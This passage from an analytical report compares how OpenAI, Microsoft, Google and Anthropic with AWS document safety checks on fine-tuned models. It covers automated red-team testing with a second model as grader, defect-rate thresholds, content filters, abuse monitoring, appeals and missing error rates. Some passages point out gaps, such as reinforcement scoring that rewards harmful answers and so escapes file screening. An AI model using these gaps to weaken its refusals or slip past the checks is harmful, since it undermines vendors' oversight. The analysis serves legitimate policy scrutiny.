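Keeping no transcript of the test protects customers who tune on confidential material, because a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers. But without a transcript, a customer who disputes a refusal has no record to request, and Microsoft's staff would have to run the test again to check whether the software judged the answers correctly.

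### One model attacks and another labels

Microsoft sells customers a tool that works much as this test seems to. In a transparency note, a document explaining an AI product's purpose and limitations, Microsoft describes the risk and safety evaluations in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The customer supplies an application's address. A GPT-4o model that Microsoft fine-tuned for this purpose sends the application hostile prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the software saves the exchanges as a test set. A second GPT-4o model then rates the severity of each answer as very low, low, medium or high and gives a reason. For some risks, the label is only true or false.

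The software turns the labels into a defect rate:

$$\text{defect rate}=\frac{\text{answers above the severity threshold}}{\text{all answers in the test set}}$$

A rule for blocking models therefore needs two numbers, a severity threshold for individual answers and a limit on the share of answers that reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tuned model gives 200 answers, of which 14 are low in severity, five medium and one high. If Microsoft counts answers of medium severity and above, the defect rate is 3%. If it also counts low ones, the rate is 10%. With a limit of 5%, the model would pass on the first count and fail on the second. Microsoft advises customers who use the tool to adjust the severity threshold to their field, but it sets both numbers itself for the fine-tuning test.

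Microsoft doesn't state that the fine-tuning test uses this tool. The strongest evidence that it does is in the fine-tuning document, where Microsoft writes that it evaluates the model with "Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics". Both also use a simulated conversation and the same four categories. But Microsoft doesn't mention fine-tuning jobs in the transparency note, and it describes the fine-tuning checks as grounded in its content filtering, a separate system. In later documentation of the evaluators, Microsoft mentions only its "hosted safety models", so the tool may no longer use GPT-4o. The test and the tool most likely share the same underlying system, but the details are too uncertain for customers to rely on.

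The difference would matter for the definitions, among other things. For its content filters, Microsoft rates technical specifications of guns as safe. In its transparency note, it counts descriptions of weapons, and even their manufacturers, as violent content. A sporting-goods shop that tunes a model on its catalogue would have no reason to worry under the filter's definitions. Under the note's definitions, the model's answers might get violence labels, though perhaps very low ones.

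If the machinery is the same, its limits carry over too. Microsoft writes that the tool works best in English. Its measure for hate and unfairness covers some gender, race and nationality groups but currently leaves out disability, sexuality and religion. Microsoft calls its measures for sexual, violent and self-harm content even less developed. A model could then pass even if fine-tuning had made it hostile to a religious minority or harmful only in Turkish.

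Microsoft also tells customers not to rely on the tool alone and to have a human decision maker review the results before anyone deploys the application. The verdict of the fine-tuning test, however, takes effect automatically, and Microsoft mentions no human reviewer. These positions are compatible if Microsoft sees the test as a minimum standard and expects customers to do their own review afterward, although customers whose models fail never reach that review.

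### Biology, chemistry and cyber misuse

Neither vendor names biological, chemical or cyber misuse as a category in its test. The nearest category in OpenAI's list is "illicit", defined as advice on how to commit illicit acts, which could well include making a nerve agent or writing malware. The "advice" category might include them too. However, OpenAI's only example is shoplifting, and the prompts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerns a pathogen. Microsoft's violence category probably covers part of this misuse. For its content filters, Microsoft classifies instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm as medium severity, but a request for help with growing a bacterium or finding a flaw in a program may not mention violence.

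OpenAI's checks aimed at biology and chemistry apply while a model is in use. In its general guide to safety checks, OpenAI describes classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. It may also block a single end user over suspicious biological or chemical activity.

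OpenAI doesn't say that these classifiers apply to tuned models or training files. It describes them under the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward", which limits them to models that its fine-tuning guides don't offer. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning and supports reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. Taken literally, the heading means that the classifiers don't check requests to tuned models. This might be deliberate, since these older models are less capable and presumably less useful to someone planning an attack. The guide that describes the classifiers links to the fine-tuning test under "Other types of safety checks", which also suggests that OpenAI treats the two separately.

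Microsoft's leaderboards, which help customers choose a model, include scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. A higher score means that the model knows more that could be dangerous. Microsoft doesn't mention the benchmark in its description of the fine-tuning test, where it would be only a partial remedy. The benchmark measures what a model knows, but the best-documented effect of fine-tuning is on which requests a model refuses, and a model that has stopped refusing would score about the same as before. The benchmark would be more useful for detecting when a customer has added to a model's knowledge by training it on dangerous technical material.

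### Both tests against the ten points

OpenAI gives customers more detail on results, while Microsoft gives more on cost and storage. OpenAI's description of its test doesn't mention whether the company charges for training a model that it then blocks, though the customer in the earlier thread who wanted $500 back evidently believed that it had. The description also doesn't specify how long OpenAI keeps the model's test answers. Microsoft's test is likely to stay in use longer, because Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, while OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform.

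| Point | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage | Documented: after training, before deployment | Documented: after training, before deployment |
| 2. Checker | Not given; error messages name `refusals_v3` | "Built-in risk and safety metrics"; models not named for this test |
| 3. Harm categories | 13; nine with usable definitions, four that refer to OpenAI's policies | Four, with definitions in related documents |
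| 4. Threshold | Predefined for each category; values not given | Predefined "acceptable rate"; value and severity level not given |
| 5. Unit and tolerance | Evaluated examples in each category; number and tolerance not given | Rate of harmful output; number of conversations not given |
| 6. Consequence | OpenAI blocks the model from deployment; charge not mentioned | Customer can't deploy the model; no charge for the training run |
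| 7. Notice | Failed categories, in a message and in `moderation_checks` events | Failed categories, in a message |
| 8. Appeal or exemption | None described; OpenAI suggests more training data | None described; customers can't change thresholds, and may revise the data and resubmit |
| 9. Error rates | Not given | Not given |
| 10. Date and version | Undated guide; names the GPT-4.1 models and links to a 2024 Model Spec | Undated page, marked as a preview; names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 |

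## What Google documents for Gemini tuning

In its guides and reference pages on tuning Gemini, its family of language models, Google doesn't describe screening uploaded data or testing the tuned model for safety. OpenAI and Microsoft each publish something about both. Google does describe abuse monitoring and filters on a model's prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain how either applies to a tuned model. It's unclear whether Google runs checks that it hasn't documented.

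### Two places to tune Gemini

Google has let customers tune Gemini through the Gemini API, its developer interface, and through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform. In 2026 Google Cloud began calling Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Tuning through the Gemini API ended in May 2025, when Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model customers could tune there. In a notice on its page *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated on 21 August 2025, Google pointed customers to Vertex AI and wrote that it planned to bring tuning back. The notice was still there in April 2026. Cristobal got the same explanation on Google's forum, in *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*.

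The notice contains nothing about safety. Only a saved copy of the developer guide from before May 2025 could show whether Google once described checks there that it doesn't describe for Vertex AI. One small difference concerns training data. In Google's programming reference *Interface SupervisedTuningDataStats*, the record that reports dropped examples is labeled "not supported in Gemini API". The label may mean that developers never got this feedback, or only that Google wrote it after tuning there had ended.

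### From upload to endpoint

The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. The customer writes a training file, ideally with at least 100 to 500 examples, and puts it in their own storage area in Cloud Storage, Google's file-hosting service, where the tuning job reads it. At this step, Google explains the file's format and location but doesn't mention screening its content.

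Next, the customer chooses a base model, a region and a few training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. A December 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lists the settings a program can send with a job, and none concerns safety. While the job runs, the customer can see a summary of the dataset and two kinds of training score, which measure how closely the model reproduces the example answers.

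When training succeeds, the customer gets an endpoint, the address to which their software sends prompts. They can use it "the same way as base Gemini". By default the job also exports intermediate checkpoints, and in Google Cloud's sample output each checkpoint has its own endpoint. Google describes no safety test of the final model or the checkpoints between the end of training and the first prompt.

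The only test in the guide is an optional evaluation that runs after the tuning job completes. It is a preview feature available in one region. The customer chooses the metrics, and Google's code example scores fluency. Customers write the grading model's prompt, so they could have it rate how harmful each answer is instead. The results go to the customer's storage, and Google doesn't describe any score that would keep a model from being used.

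### Dropped examples and their reasons

If Google removed unsafe lines from training files, the technical reference for tuning jobs would be the most likely place to find evidence of it, because it lists what the software reports back. The February 2026 version of Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes a field that counts the examples a job dropped. The listed reasons are too many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), an invalid image or too many images, followed by "etc." Another field gives a partial sample of the dropped examples' line numbers, and a third gives a "user-facing reason" for each.

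All the listed reasons concern format and length. But the list includes "etc." and the field accepts any text, so a safety reason could appear there without a change to the reference. The same is true of the field that explains why a whole job failed, since Google doesn't list its possible errors here.

Google seems to have added the reasons field during 2025. The field is missing from Google Cloud's reference for an early-2025 version of its Ruby library but appears in the June 2026 version.

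In the forum thread *Finetuning text dataset with function calls*, a customer quotes the rejection message "Dataset example 1 of 14 contains an unsupported modality". The unsupported modality was a function call (a request by the model to run a piece of software). The message also lists the content types the model accepts and reproduces the faulty line. The same file had worked for Gemini 2.0 Flash but failed for 2.5 Flash. Explaining a format error doesn't help someone with bad intentions, so the message doesn't show how Google would word a safety refusal, if it issues any.

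### Filters on prompts and answers

Google's safety documentation covers filters in the most detail. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* (July 2026) divides them into fixed filters, which customers can't change, and configurable ones.

According to that page, the fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information in answers. They can also block a prompt because of prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* (September 2026) lists child sexual abuse material and recitation (the reproduction of copyrighted text) under the fixed protection. The filter page has a separate citation filter for recitation, so the two pages may just group the same filters differently. That wouldn't explain why *Safety (Responsible AI)* leaves personal information out of the fixed protection.

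The configurable filters apply only to answers. They cover four harm categories, each with a one-sentence definition: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the filter scores an answer from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be harmful and again on how severe the harm would be. It sorts each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the level at which the filter blocks answers.

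By default, either the probability score or the severity score can trigger a block. In Google Cloud's sample output, the filter rates an answer as dangerous content with high probability (0.95) and medium severity (0.43), and blocks it. Even the most lenient blocking setting, which acts only on a high score, would block that answer because of its probability. Filters set in Google's web console use only the probability score.

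For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the filter is off by default, so it blocks nothing and returns no scores. In a code example further down the same page, Google still labels "block medium and above" as the default, which may be left over from earlier models. A Google Cloud blog post also gives the default as off.

Google doesn't mention tuned models when it explains these categories and thresholds, but it gives some reasons to expect the filters to work for them too. The Google Cloud post describes the filters as functioning independently of the Gemini models, so changing a model's weights shouldn't disable them. Software also uses the same command to prompt tuned and base models, and the filter settings are sent with that command. However, the example for setting thresholds uses Google's shared endpoint for base models, while a tuned model has an endpoint in the customer's own project.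 Google also ties each version of the configurable filters to a model version, and a tuned model gets its own version number. The tuned model presumably keeps the filter of the model it came from, but Google doesn't say this.

If the filters do apply unchanged, their default setting matters more for tuned models than for base ones. The configurable filters would be a second barrier when tuning has weakened a model's refusals, but they are off by default on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later. A customer who turns them on could also use their scores to compare the tuned model with the base model on the same prompts.

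Google Cloud's safety overview lists further layers, such as written instructions to the model and a second Gemini model that checks answers. It says the configurable filters "may occasionally" block harmless content or miss harmful content, but gives no rates. It also recommends that customers run regular safety evaluations, including tests by people who try to make the model misbehave. The August 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* already recommended that customers test for safety and monitor their applications. Tuning would be an obvious occasion for such a test, but the overview doesn't name it as one. A June 2026 version of the overview, published under the Vertex AI name, has nearly the same text and doesn't mention tuning either.

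### Abuse monitoring

On Vertex AI, Google uses automated classifiers to detect violations of its usage policies, including its Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts, and its employees may read the flagged ones and contact the customer. A customer who doesn't fix the problem can lose access to Vertex AI or Google Cloud. Customers with a negotiated contract, called a Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt from this logging by default.

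Google Cloud kept logged prompts for up to 30 days in September 2025. By August 2026, it had extended the limit to 90 days. The autumn 2026 version of its documentation also has separate rules for what it calls Google Frontier Models, a category that covers only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). For that model, Google may log answers as well as prompts, for up to 30 days.

The ordinary monitoring covers "Google's Generative AI Services", which is broad enough to include prompts to a tuned model. Google doesn't confirm that those prompts are monitored, and it doesn't mention training files. Fine-tuning comes up on the page only in Google's privacy promise not to use the logged data to train or fine-tune models.

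For the Gemini API, Google says its automated systems scan "API usage" for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, the same four categories as in the configurable filters. "API usage" more naturally means prompts and answers, but it could have included uploaded training files when the Gemini API still allowed tuning. Google's Trust and Safety Team also reviews projects by hand. For Vertex AI, Google's description of the monitoring doesn't list categories. The August 2026 version referred readers to the filter page for how the classifiers work, but the autumn version doesn't.

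### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3.5

In September 2024, the sample job in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 1.0 Pro. Its code started a job, waited for it to end and printed the endpoint, as the 2026 code does. The accompanying guide, *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models*, linked to instructions for moving tuning data over from PaLM, the model family before Gemini. The changes since then mostly concern what customers can put into a training file and which methods they can use.

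After Gemini 1.0, Google changed the format of tuning examples and added images, audio, video and documents. Its published limits for these additions concern size. In August 2025, the limits in Google Cloud's *Document tuning* were 300 PDF pages and four PDF files per example for both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0. OpenAI, by contrast, excludes training images that show people or faces.

The change that affects safety most directly is the filters' new default, introduced with Gemini 2.5. For models that reason before they answer, Google Cloud also recommends turning reasoning off or to a minimum on tuned tasks, because supervised tuning teaches the model to copy answers without reasoning first. Google cites quality and cost as its reasons, and doesn't discuss whether a model that reasons less also refuses less reliably.

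Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* (August 2026) explains that customers can now also tune with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An upload check for this method would need to consider the labels, because tuning on a harmful answer teaches the model to avoid it if it is marked as rejected and to produce it if it is marked as preferred.

Google introduced reinforcement tuning with Gemini 3.5 Flash and describes it in *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* (June 2026). As at OpenAI, customers define the scoring. They can combine up to 16 scoring functions, including their own code or a web service they run, according to Google Cloud's autumn 2026 overview of tuning. After a successful job, Google deploys the last checkpoint to an endpoint in the customer's project. It again describes no safety test between the end of the job and deployment.

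With reinforcement tuning, the training file is less useful for predicting how the tuned model will behave. The file contains prompts and reference material, but what the model learns depends on which answers score well. A customer could upload harmless prompts and reward careless medical advice, which screening the file would miss. Customers can also apply reinforcement tuning to a model they have already tuned, and Google doesn't describe a check between the two rounds of tuning.

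### The nearest statement on tuning data

Google comes closest to a rule about the content of training data in its advice on quality. In its overview of tuning, Google Cloud writes that "High-quality, well-labeled data is crucial for good performance and better than quantity." It adds that the data should resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Harmful data, such as well-written instructions for fraud, could meet both recommendations.

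The table lists the main pages and their dates.

| Google page | Version | What it contains on tuning data or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning guide | July 2026 | Optional evaluation with the customer's own metrics |
| Overview of tuning | Autumn 2026 | Advice on data quality |
| Reinforcement tuning | June 2026 | Scoring that the customer defines |
| Tuning settings | December 2025 | File format and training settings |
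| Tuning job reference | February 2026 | Reasons for dropped examples: length and images, "etc." |
| Safety overview | September 2026 | Layers of protection, and advice to run safety evaluations |
| Content filters | July 2026 | Harm categories and thresholds for answers |
| Abuse monitoring | Autumn 2026 | Classifiers, logging and human review of prompts |

Google's job reference doesn't mention safety checks on tuning data, but this is weak evidence about Google's practice, since OpenAI's reference also leaves out a test that OpenAI describes elsewhere. Google's guides and safety overview don't mention such checks either, so a customer who reads all of these pages still can't predict whether Google will accept a sensitive training file.

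### Google against the ten points

| Point | Training file and finished model | Prompts and answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage | No safety check described | Filters at the time of each answer; abuse monitoring |
| 2. Checker | Not given | Filters and "automated safety classifiers", then Google employees |
| 3. Harm categories | None | Four configurable, with definitions; fixed ones differ between two pages |
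| 4. Threshold | Not given | Filters: published levels that the customer sets, off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Monitoring: not given |
| 5. Unit and tolerance | Single examples, for format and length only | Filters: each answer. Monitoring: "suspicious activity", undefined |
| 6. Consequence | Dropped examples, for format and length only | Blocked answer; suspension or loss of access |
| 7. Notice | Number of dropped examples, with sample line numbers and reasons | A code for the block, and scores if the filter is on |
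| 8. Appeal or exemption | None described | Customers can change filter thresholds; some contracts exempt them from prompt logging |
| 9. Error rates | Not given | Errors acknowledged, rates not given |
| 10. Date and version | Sample jobs name the models; no safety statement to date | Pages name models; tuned models not mentioned |

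## What Anthropic and Amazon document for Claude tuning

Anthropic has offered hosted fine-tuning of its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that sells access to models from several companies. Anthropic supplied the model, the tuning method and the usage rules, while AWS ran the jobs and dealt with customers, so either company could describe the safety checks. Anthropic's announcement has one sentence on the safety of tuned models. AWS mentions automated tests of tuning jobs in a list of error messages and a remark about billing, where customers could easily miss them.

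### When customers could tune Claude

AWS first offered Claude tuning as a consulting service. From early 2024, its experts tuned Claude models on a customer's data and worked with Anthropic's scientists to "align the fine-tuned models to meet your needs". Here "align" seems to mean fitting the model to the customer's task, but people from both companies were involved in each project.

Self-service tuning began as a preview on 10 July 2024, when Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced it for one model in one AWS Region (a group of data centres in Oregon). According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*, customers had to request access through their account team or a support ticket, but AWS didn't say there how it would choose among them. General availability followed on 1 November 2024, still only in Oregon, according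 to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

New fine-tuning jobs ended about 16 months later, when Claude 3 Haiku became a "Legacy" model in Oregon on 10 March 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers can't start a fine-tuning job on a model with that status, which is the stage before retirement. Customers who had already tuned the model could keep their existing deployments for the time being, but AWS urged them to move to a newer model before the end-of-life date, which is 10 September 2026 in Oregon according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. The untuned model reaches end of life in November 2026 in six other Regions, none of which AWS lists for tuning.

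Two other documents could mislead readers about Claude tuning. The July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, as tunable, more than four months after it closed to new jobs. The sample code in *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024), a guide in Anthropic's collection of code examples, names the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Region in Virginia. Somebody probably updated the model name without checking whether customers can tune that model.

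When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, it said AWS customers would get exclusive early access to tuning on new Claude models for a period. AWS's list doesn't show a second tunable Claude model. In both 2024 announcements, AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude, and Anthropic's announcement and guide mention no other cloud. There has apparently been no public way to start tuning a Claude model since 10 March 2026, although a large customer could have a private arrangement.

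### Anthropic's claim about preserved safety

In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic writes that its "fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This claim is about how the model is trained. Anthropic doesn't mention in the announcement whether it screens the training file or tests the finished model.

Anthropic's claim has no conditions, so read literally it covers every file a customer might upload, including instructions for fraud. Anthropic more likely meant ordinary business data. Even that narrower claim would be useful, because harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

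"Low risk" and "preserves" are also vague. Suppose Claude 3 Haiku complied with 1% of dangerous requests before tuning and 3% afterwards (these numbers are invented). The rate would have tripled, but someone could still call 3% low and say that tuning had preserved the low risk. To judge the claim, a reader would need both rates, measured on the same prompts, for several kinds of training file.

Anthropic gives neither, and the figures in the announcement concern quality and cost. In Anthropic's own trial, tuning raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy at moderating internet forum comments from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its support agents' responses. A tuned model could achieve these results and still refuse fewer dangerous requests than it did before tuning.

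The documentation also doesn't describe the technique. Anthropic might mix examples of good refusals into every customer's data, limit how far training can move the weights, or train only a small added component. These methods would have different weaknesses. For example, added refusals might offset the accidental effects of harmless data but still fail against a customer who uploads thousands of harmful examples. Anthropic may have counted safety tests as part of its "technique", but that would be an unusual use of the word.

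Other documents add little. Hershey's guide sets rules for the format of the training file (for example, the first message must come from the user and the last from the assistant) and doesn't discuss content or safety. In August 2025, the first results of a search for "tuning" in Anthropic's help centre were an introduction to Bedrock and an article on Claude's writing styles. AWS refers customers to a model card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for details of how Anthropic developed the model. The model launched in March 2024, four months before the tuning preview, so a card written for the launch would mostly describe the untuned model. AWS doesn't repeat Anthropic's claim in its own announcements and promises only that the customer's data and private copy of the model are secure.

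### Automated tests of tuning jobs

The clearest evidence of a safety check is an error message in the August 2026 version of AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. It appears in the only entry in the section on third-party licence terms. In the message, AWS tells the customer that automated tests flagged the job for materials "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms" and asks them to contact support. Below it, AWS advises customers to make sure the training dataset contains nothing that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies.

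The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also mentions automated tests, at the end of a paragraph about suspending accounts. AWS warns there that customers may have to pay for a failed tuning job if the tests detect "model responses" that conflict with the model provider's terms.

These two statements may describe different checks. "Materials" and the advice about the dataset suggest screening at upload. "Model responses" suggests a test of the tuned model. The warning about cost fits such a test, since AWS would already have spent computing time on training. "Model responses" could also mean the example answers in the training file, but this is less likely.

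A single test of the finished model could also explain both statements. If the model fails, the customer can do little except change the data, and OpenAI and Microsoft give much the same advice after a failed test. The evidence therefore supports a test of the tuned model fairly well, while screening at upload is plausible but unconfirmed. "Our automated tests" suggests that AWS runs the tests, but AWS doesn't say whether Anthropic designed them or sees the results.

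The tests don't contradict Anthropic's claim, but they suggest that the two companies didn't rely on a careful training method alone.

The reason for a refusal is hard to work out from the message. Licence terms can cover much more than harmful content, such as who may use a product and for what. AWS narrows this down by pointing to the usage policies, but it doesn't identify a harm category or a line of the file, which can have up to 10,000 lines for Claude 3 Haiku. AWS uses the word "potentially", so the flag is only a suspicion, but the customer still doesn't get a usable model.

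Training data for classifiers is a hard case, as it is at OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic demonstrated tuning with a classifier for insults, threats and explicit content in comments. If AWS applied its advice literally, it might refuse the data for the use Anthropic advertised, and it doesn't say whether it makes an exception.

### What the tuning guides leave out

A customer who followed AWS's instructions wouldn't learn about these tests. The rules for Claude 3 Haiku in AWS's *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models* concern format and size: at least 32 examples, no more than 32,000 tokens in each, and a training file of up to 10 GB. AWS also sets a quota on the total number of training and validation examples, which customers can ask to raise. AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* covers the steps of starting a job, from choosing the model to choosing where to save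 the training scores, and doesn't mention a content check.

The launch walk-through, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, comes closest to giving a rule about the training text itself. It tells customers to avoid two labels that mark speaker turns, presumably because they could confuse the model. It also recommends using larger Claude models to write training data, so the tests are unlikely to screen for Claude-generated text, whatever else Anthropic's licence terms forbid.

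AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers access, file format and image size errors. For failed jobs, it refers customers to the troubleshooting page, which includes the message about Anthropic's terms. So AWS documents the tests, but customers would normally find that entry only after a job had failed.

AWS gives more feedback to customers who use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. According to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*, these customers get a report of which prompts the software accepted or rejected, with reasons. AWS limits this report to distillation. A similar report for fine-tuning would at least show customers which examples to remove, if AWS does screen the file.

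### Abuse detection and its changing text

The rest of the June 2026 abuse-detection text is about models in use. AWS runs classifiers that assign prompts and answers a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS writes that it "may" run them on its own models and on those of other companies, and that this "may include" models that customers have fine-tuned in Bedrock. This wording allows AWS to monitor a tuned Claude model but doesn't commit it to doing so. It is more explicit than Google's documentation, which doesn't mention tuned models in this context.

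None of this is a check on training data. "User inputs" here most naturally means prompts, and AWS looks for recurring behaviour, which can only appear over time. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the account holder with questions, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't answer or comply. AWS says the process is fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. It doesn't share prompts or answers with model providers, though it may share the classifiers' scores. Anthropic could therefore learn of a problem with how a tuned model is used without seeing the prompts or answers.

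AWS has changed this text at least once since then, and probably also between 2024 and 2026. The August 2024 text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* contains neither the sentence on tuned models nor the warning about paying for failed jobs. That version is weak evidence because it survives on an unrelated website, not on AWS's own site or in a web archive. The copy looks authentic, though, because most of its wording matches the official 2026 text, and it refers to "Titan", Amazon's older model family, where the later version has "first-party". If the copy is accurate, AWS added both sentences after the preview of Claude tuning had begun, and removed the word "anonymized" from its description of the scores it may share with model providers.

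By autumn 2026, the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* on AWS's European documentation site was shorter and very different. Both sentences about tuning are gone, as is the general promise that no human reviews prompts and answers. Instead, AWS has rules for named models:

- For most OpenAI models, it keeps prompts and answers that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days.
- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all of them for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review the flagged ones.

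Eligible customers can get exemptions, and AWS doesn't share the stored text with the model providers. Neither of the two Claude models is on the July 2026 list of tunable models.

The June and autumn versions come from different AWS sites, and AWS warns that the services it documents may differ in its European cloud. But the two sites seem to share much of their text. For example, the rule that closes tuning on Legacy models is nearly identical on both, so the global page has probably changed in the same way.

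AWS had an innocent reason to delete the warning about failed jobs. According to the dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and the earlier lifecycle page, every non-Amazon model on the July 2026 tuning list had become a Legacy model or reached its end of life by 30 September 2026. Only Amazon's own models on that list could still have been open to new jobs, so a warning about other companies' terms would have had little use. This doesn't explain why AWS also deleted the sentence on monitoring, since customers could still be using models they had tuned earlier. AWS may still run classifiers on those models, but it no longer documents this on the European site.

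### Where a customer can dispute a refusal

The error message sends the customer to support, which for Bedrock means AWS. Anthropic's *I use Claude in Amazon Bedrock* also refers Bedrock customers to AWS Support or their AWS account manager. In an earlier version, from May 2024, Anthropic explained that Amazon would handle everyday support "with escalation to Anthropic as needed". The 2026 version doesn't mention escalation, though AWS staff may well still pass difficult cases to Anthropic.

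The customer therefore has to take a dispute about Anthropic's rules to AWS. AWS support can check whether a job failed for technical reasons, but only Anthropic can say with authority how its usage policies apply to a set of training examples. Neither company describes how a dispute would reach Anthropic or how long a decision would take.

AWS explains on its blog for government customers that some restrictions in a model provider's usage policy allow exceptions, which customers request from the provider. The advice covers planned uses of a model and doesn't mention tuning, though an agency with Anthropic's permission for an unusual use could reasonably expect that permission to cover the training data too. In Ayala's case at Microsoft, an approved exemption for a deployed model did not extend to training.

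### Claude tuning against the ten points

Anthropic's claim about its technique is enough to fill in only two of the ten checklist items, the date and the model. The table therefore covers AWS's statements, using the June 2026 text for models in use.

| Point | Tuning jobs | Prompts and answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage | Probably after training; a check of the training file is possible | During use; "may include" tuned models |
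| 2. Checker | "Automated tests", not described | Classifiers; also matching against known images of child sexual abuse |
| 3. Harm categories | None named; AWS refers to Anthropic's licence terms and usage policies | Incitement to violence as an example; child sexual abuse material |
| 4. Threshold | Not given | Not given |
| 5. Unit and tolerance | The message concerns the whole job; tolerance not given | Recurring behaviour; number of violations not given |
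| 6. Consequence | Failed job, which the customer may have to pay for | Questions by email, then possible suspension; blocked requests for child sexual abuse images |
| 7. Notice | A general message without categories or line numbers | Email to the account's address |
| 8. Appeal or exemption | AWS Support; no procedure described | AWS Support; no procedure described |
| 9. Error rates | Not given | Not given |
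| 10. Date and version | Undated page; names Anthropic but no model | Undated page; text later rewritten on the European site |

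## Error rates: what is published and what is missing

Upload screening and the tuned-model test can each pass something harmful or block something harmless, so a customer needs four error rates to judge how reliable a vendor's checks are.

| Check | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upload screening | Share of acceptable training files that the vendor rejects | Share of harmful training files that the vendor accepts |
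| Tuned-model test | Share of safe models that the vendor blocks | Share of unsafe models that the vendor releases |

A customer whose file is rejected will also want to know how likely the rejection is to be a mistake. That depends partly on what share of the files the vendor receives are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 files are harmful, and that the check catches 90 of them and wrongly rejects 1% of the other 9,900. The vendor then rejects 189 files, 99 of which are acceptable. It could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 1% even though more than half of its rejections were mistakes. The many forum complaints about harmless data could therefore come from either a fairly accurate check or a poor one.

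None of the documents discussed in the earlier sections gives any of the four rates, whether for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Claude tuning on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI says only that "too many" failures in a category block a model, and Microsoft says only that harmful output must stay below "an acceptable rate". Google admits that its filters make mistakes, but those filters check prompts and answers while a model is in use, not tuning data. A rate could still appear in a document not covered here, such as a system card (a vendor's report on a new model's abilities and risks) or a customer contract.

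OpenAI and Microsoft do publish some accuracy results for related software, and these are the nearest substitutes.

### OpenAI's scores for its public moderation model

In the information sheet for developers, dated 2 June 2026, OpenAI reports its public moderation model's area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. The classifier flags a text when its score is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful texts but usually flags more harmless ones too, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

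Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the classifier's performance in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores roughly the share of test texts that belong to the category, so about 0.05 if one text in twenty does.

| Main category | Score | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
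| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |

Every subcategory scores lower than its main category. Subcategories may be harder to recognise, since the classifier has to detect, for example, both harassment and a threat. They are also rarer, and rarity alone tends to lower this score. The sheet doesn't give the number of test texts in each category, so readers can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

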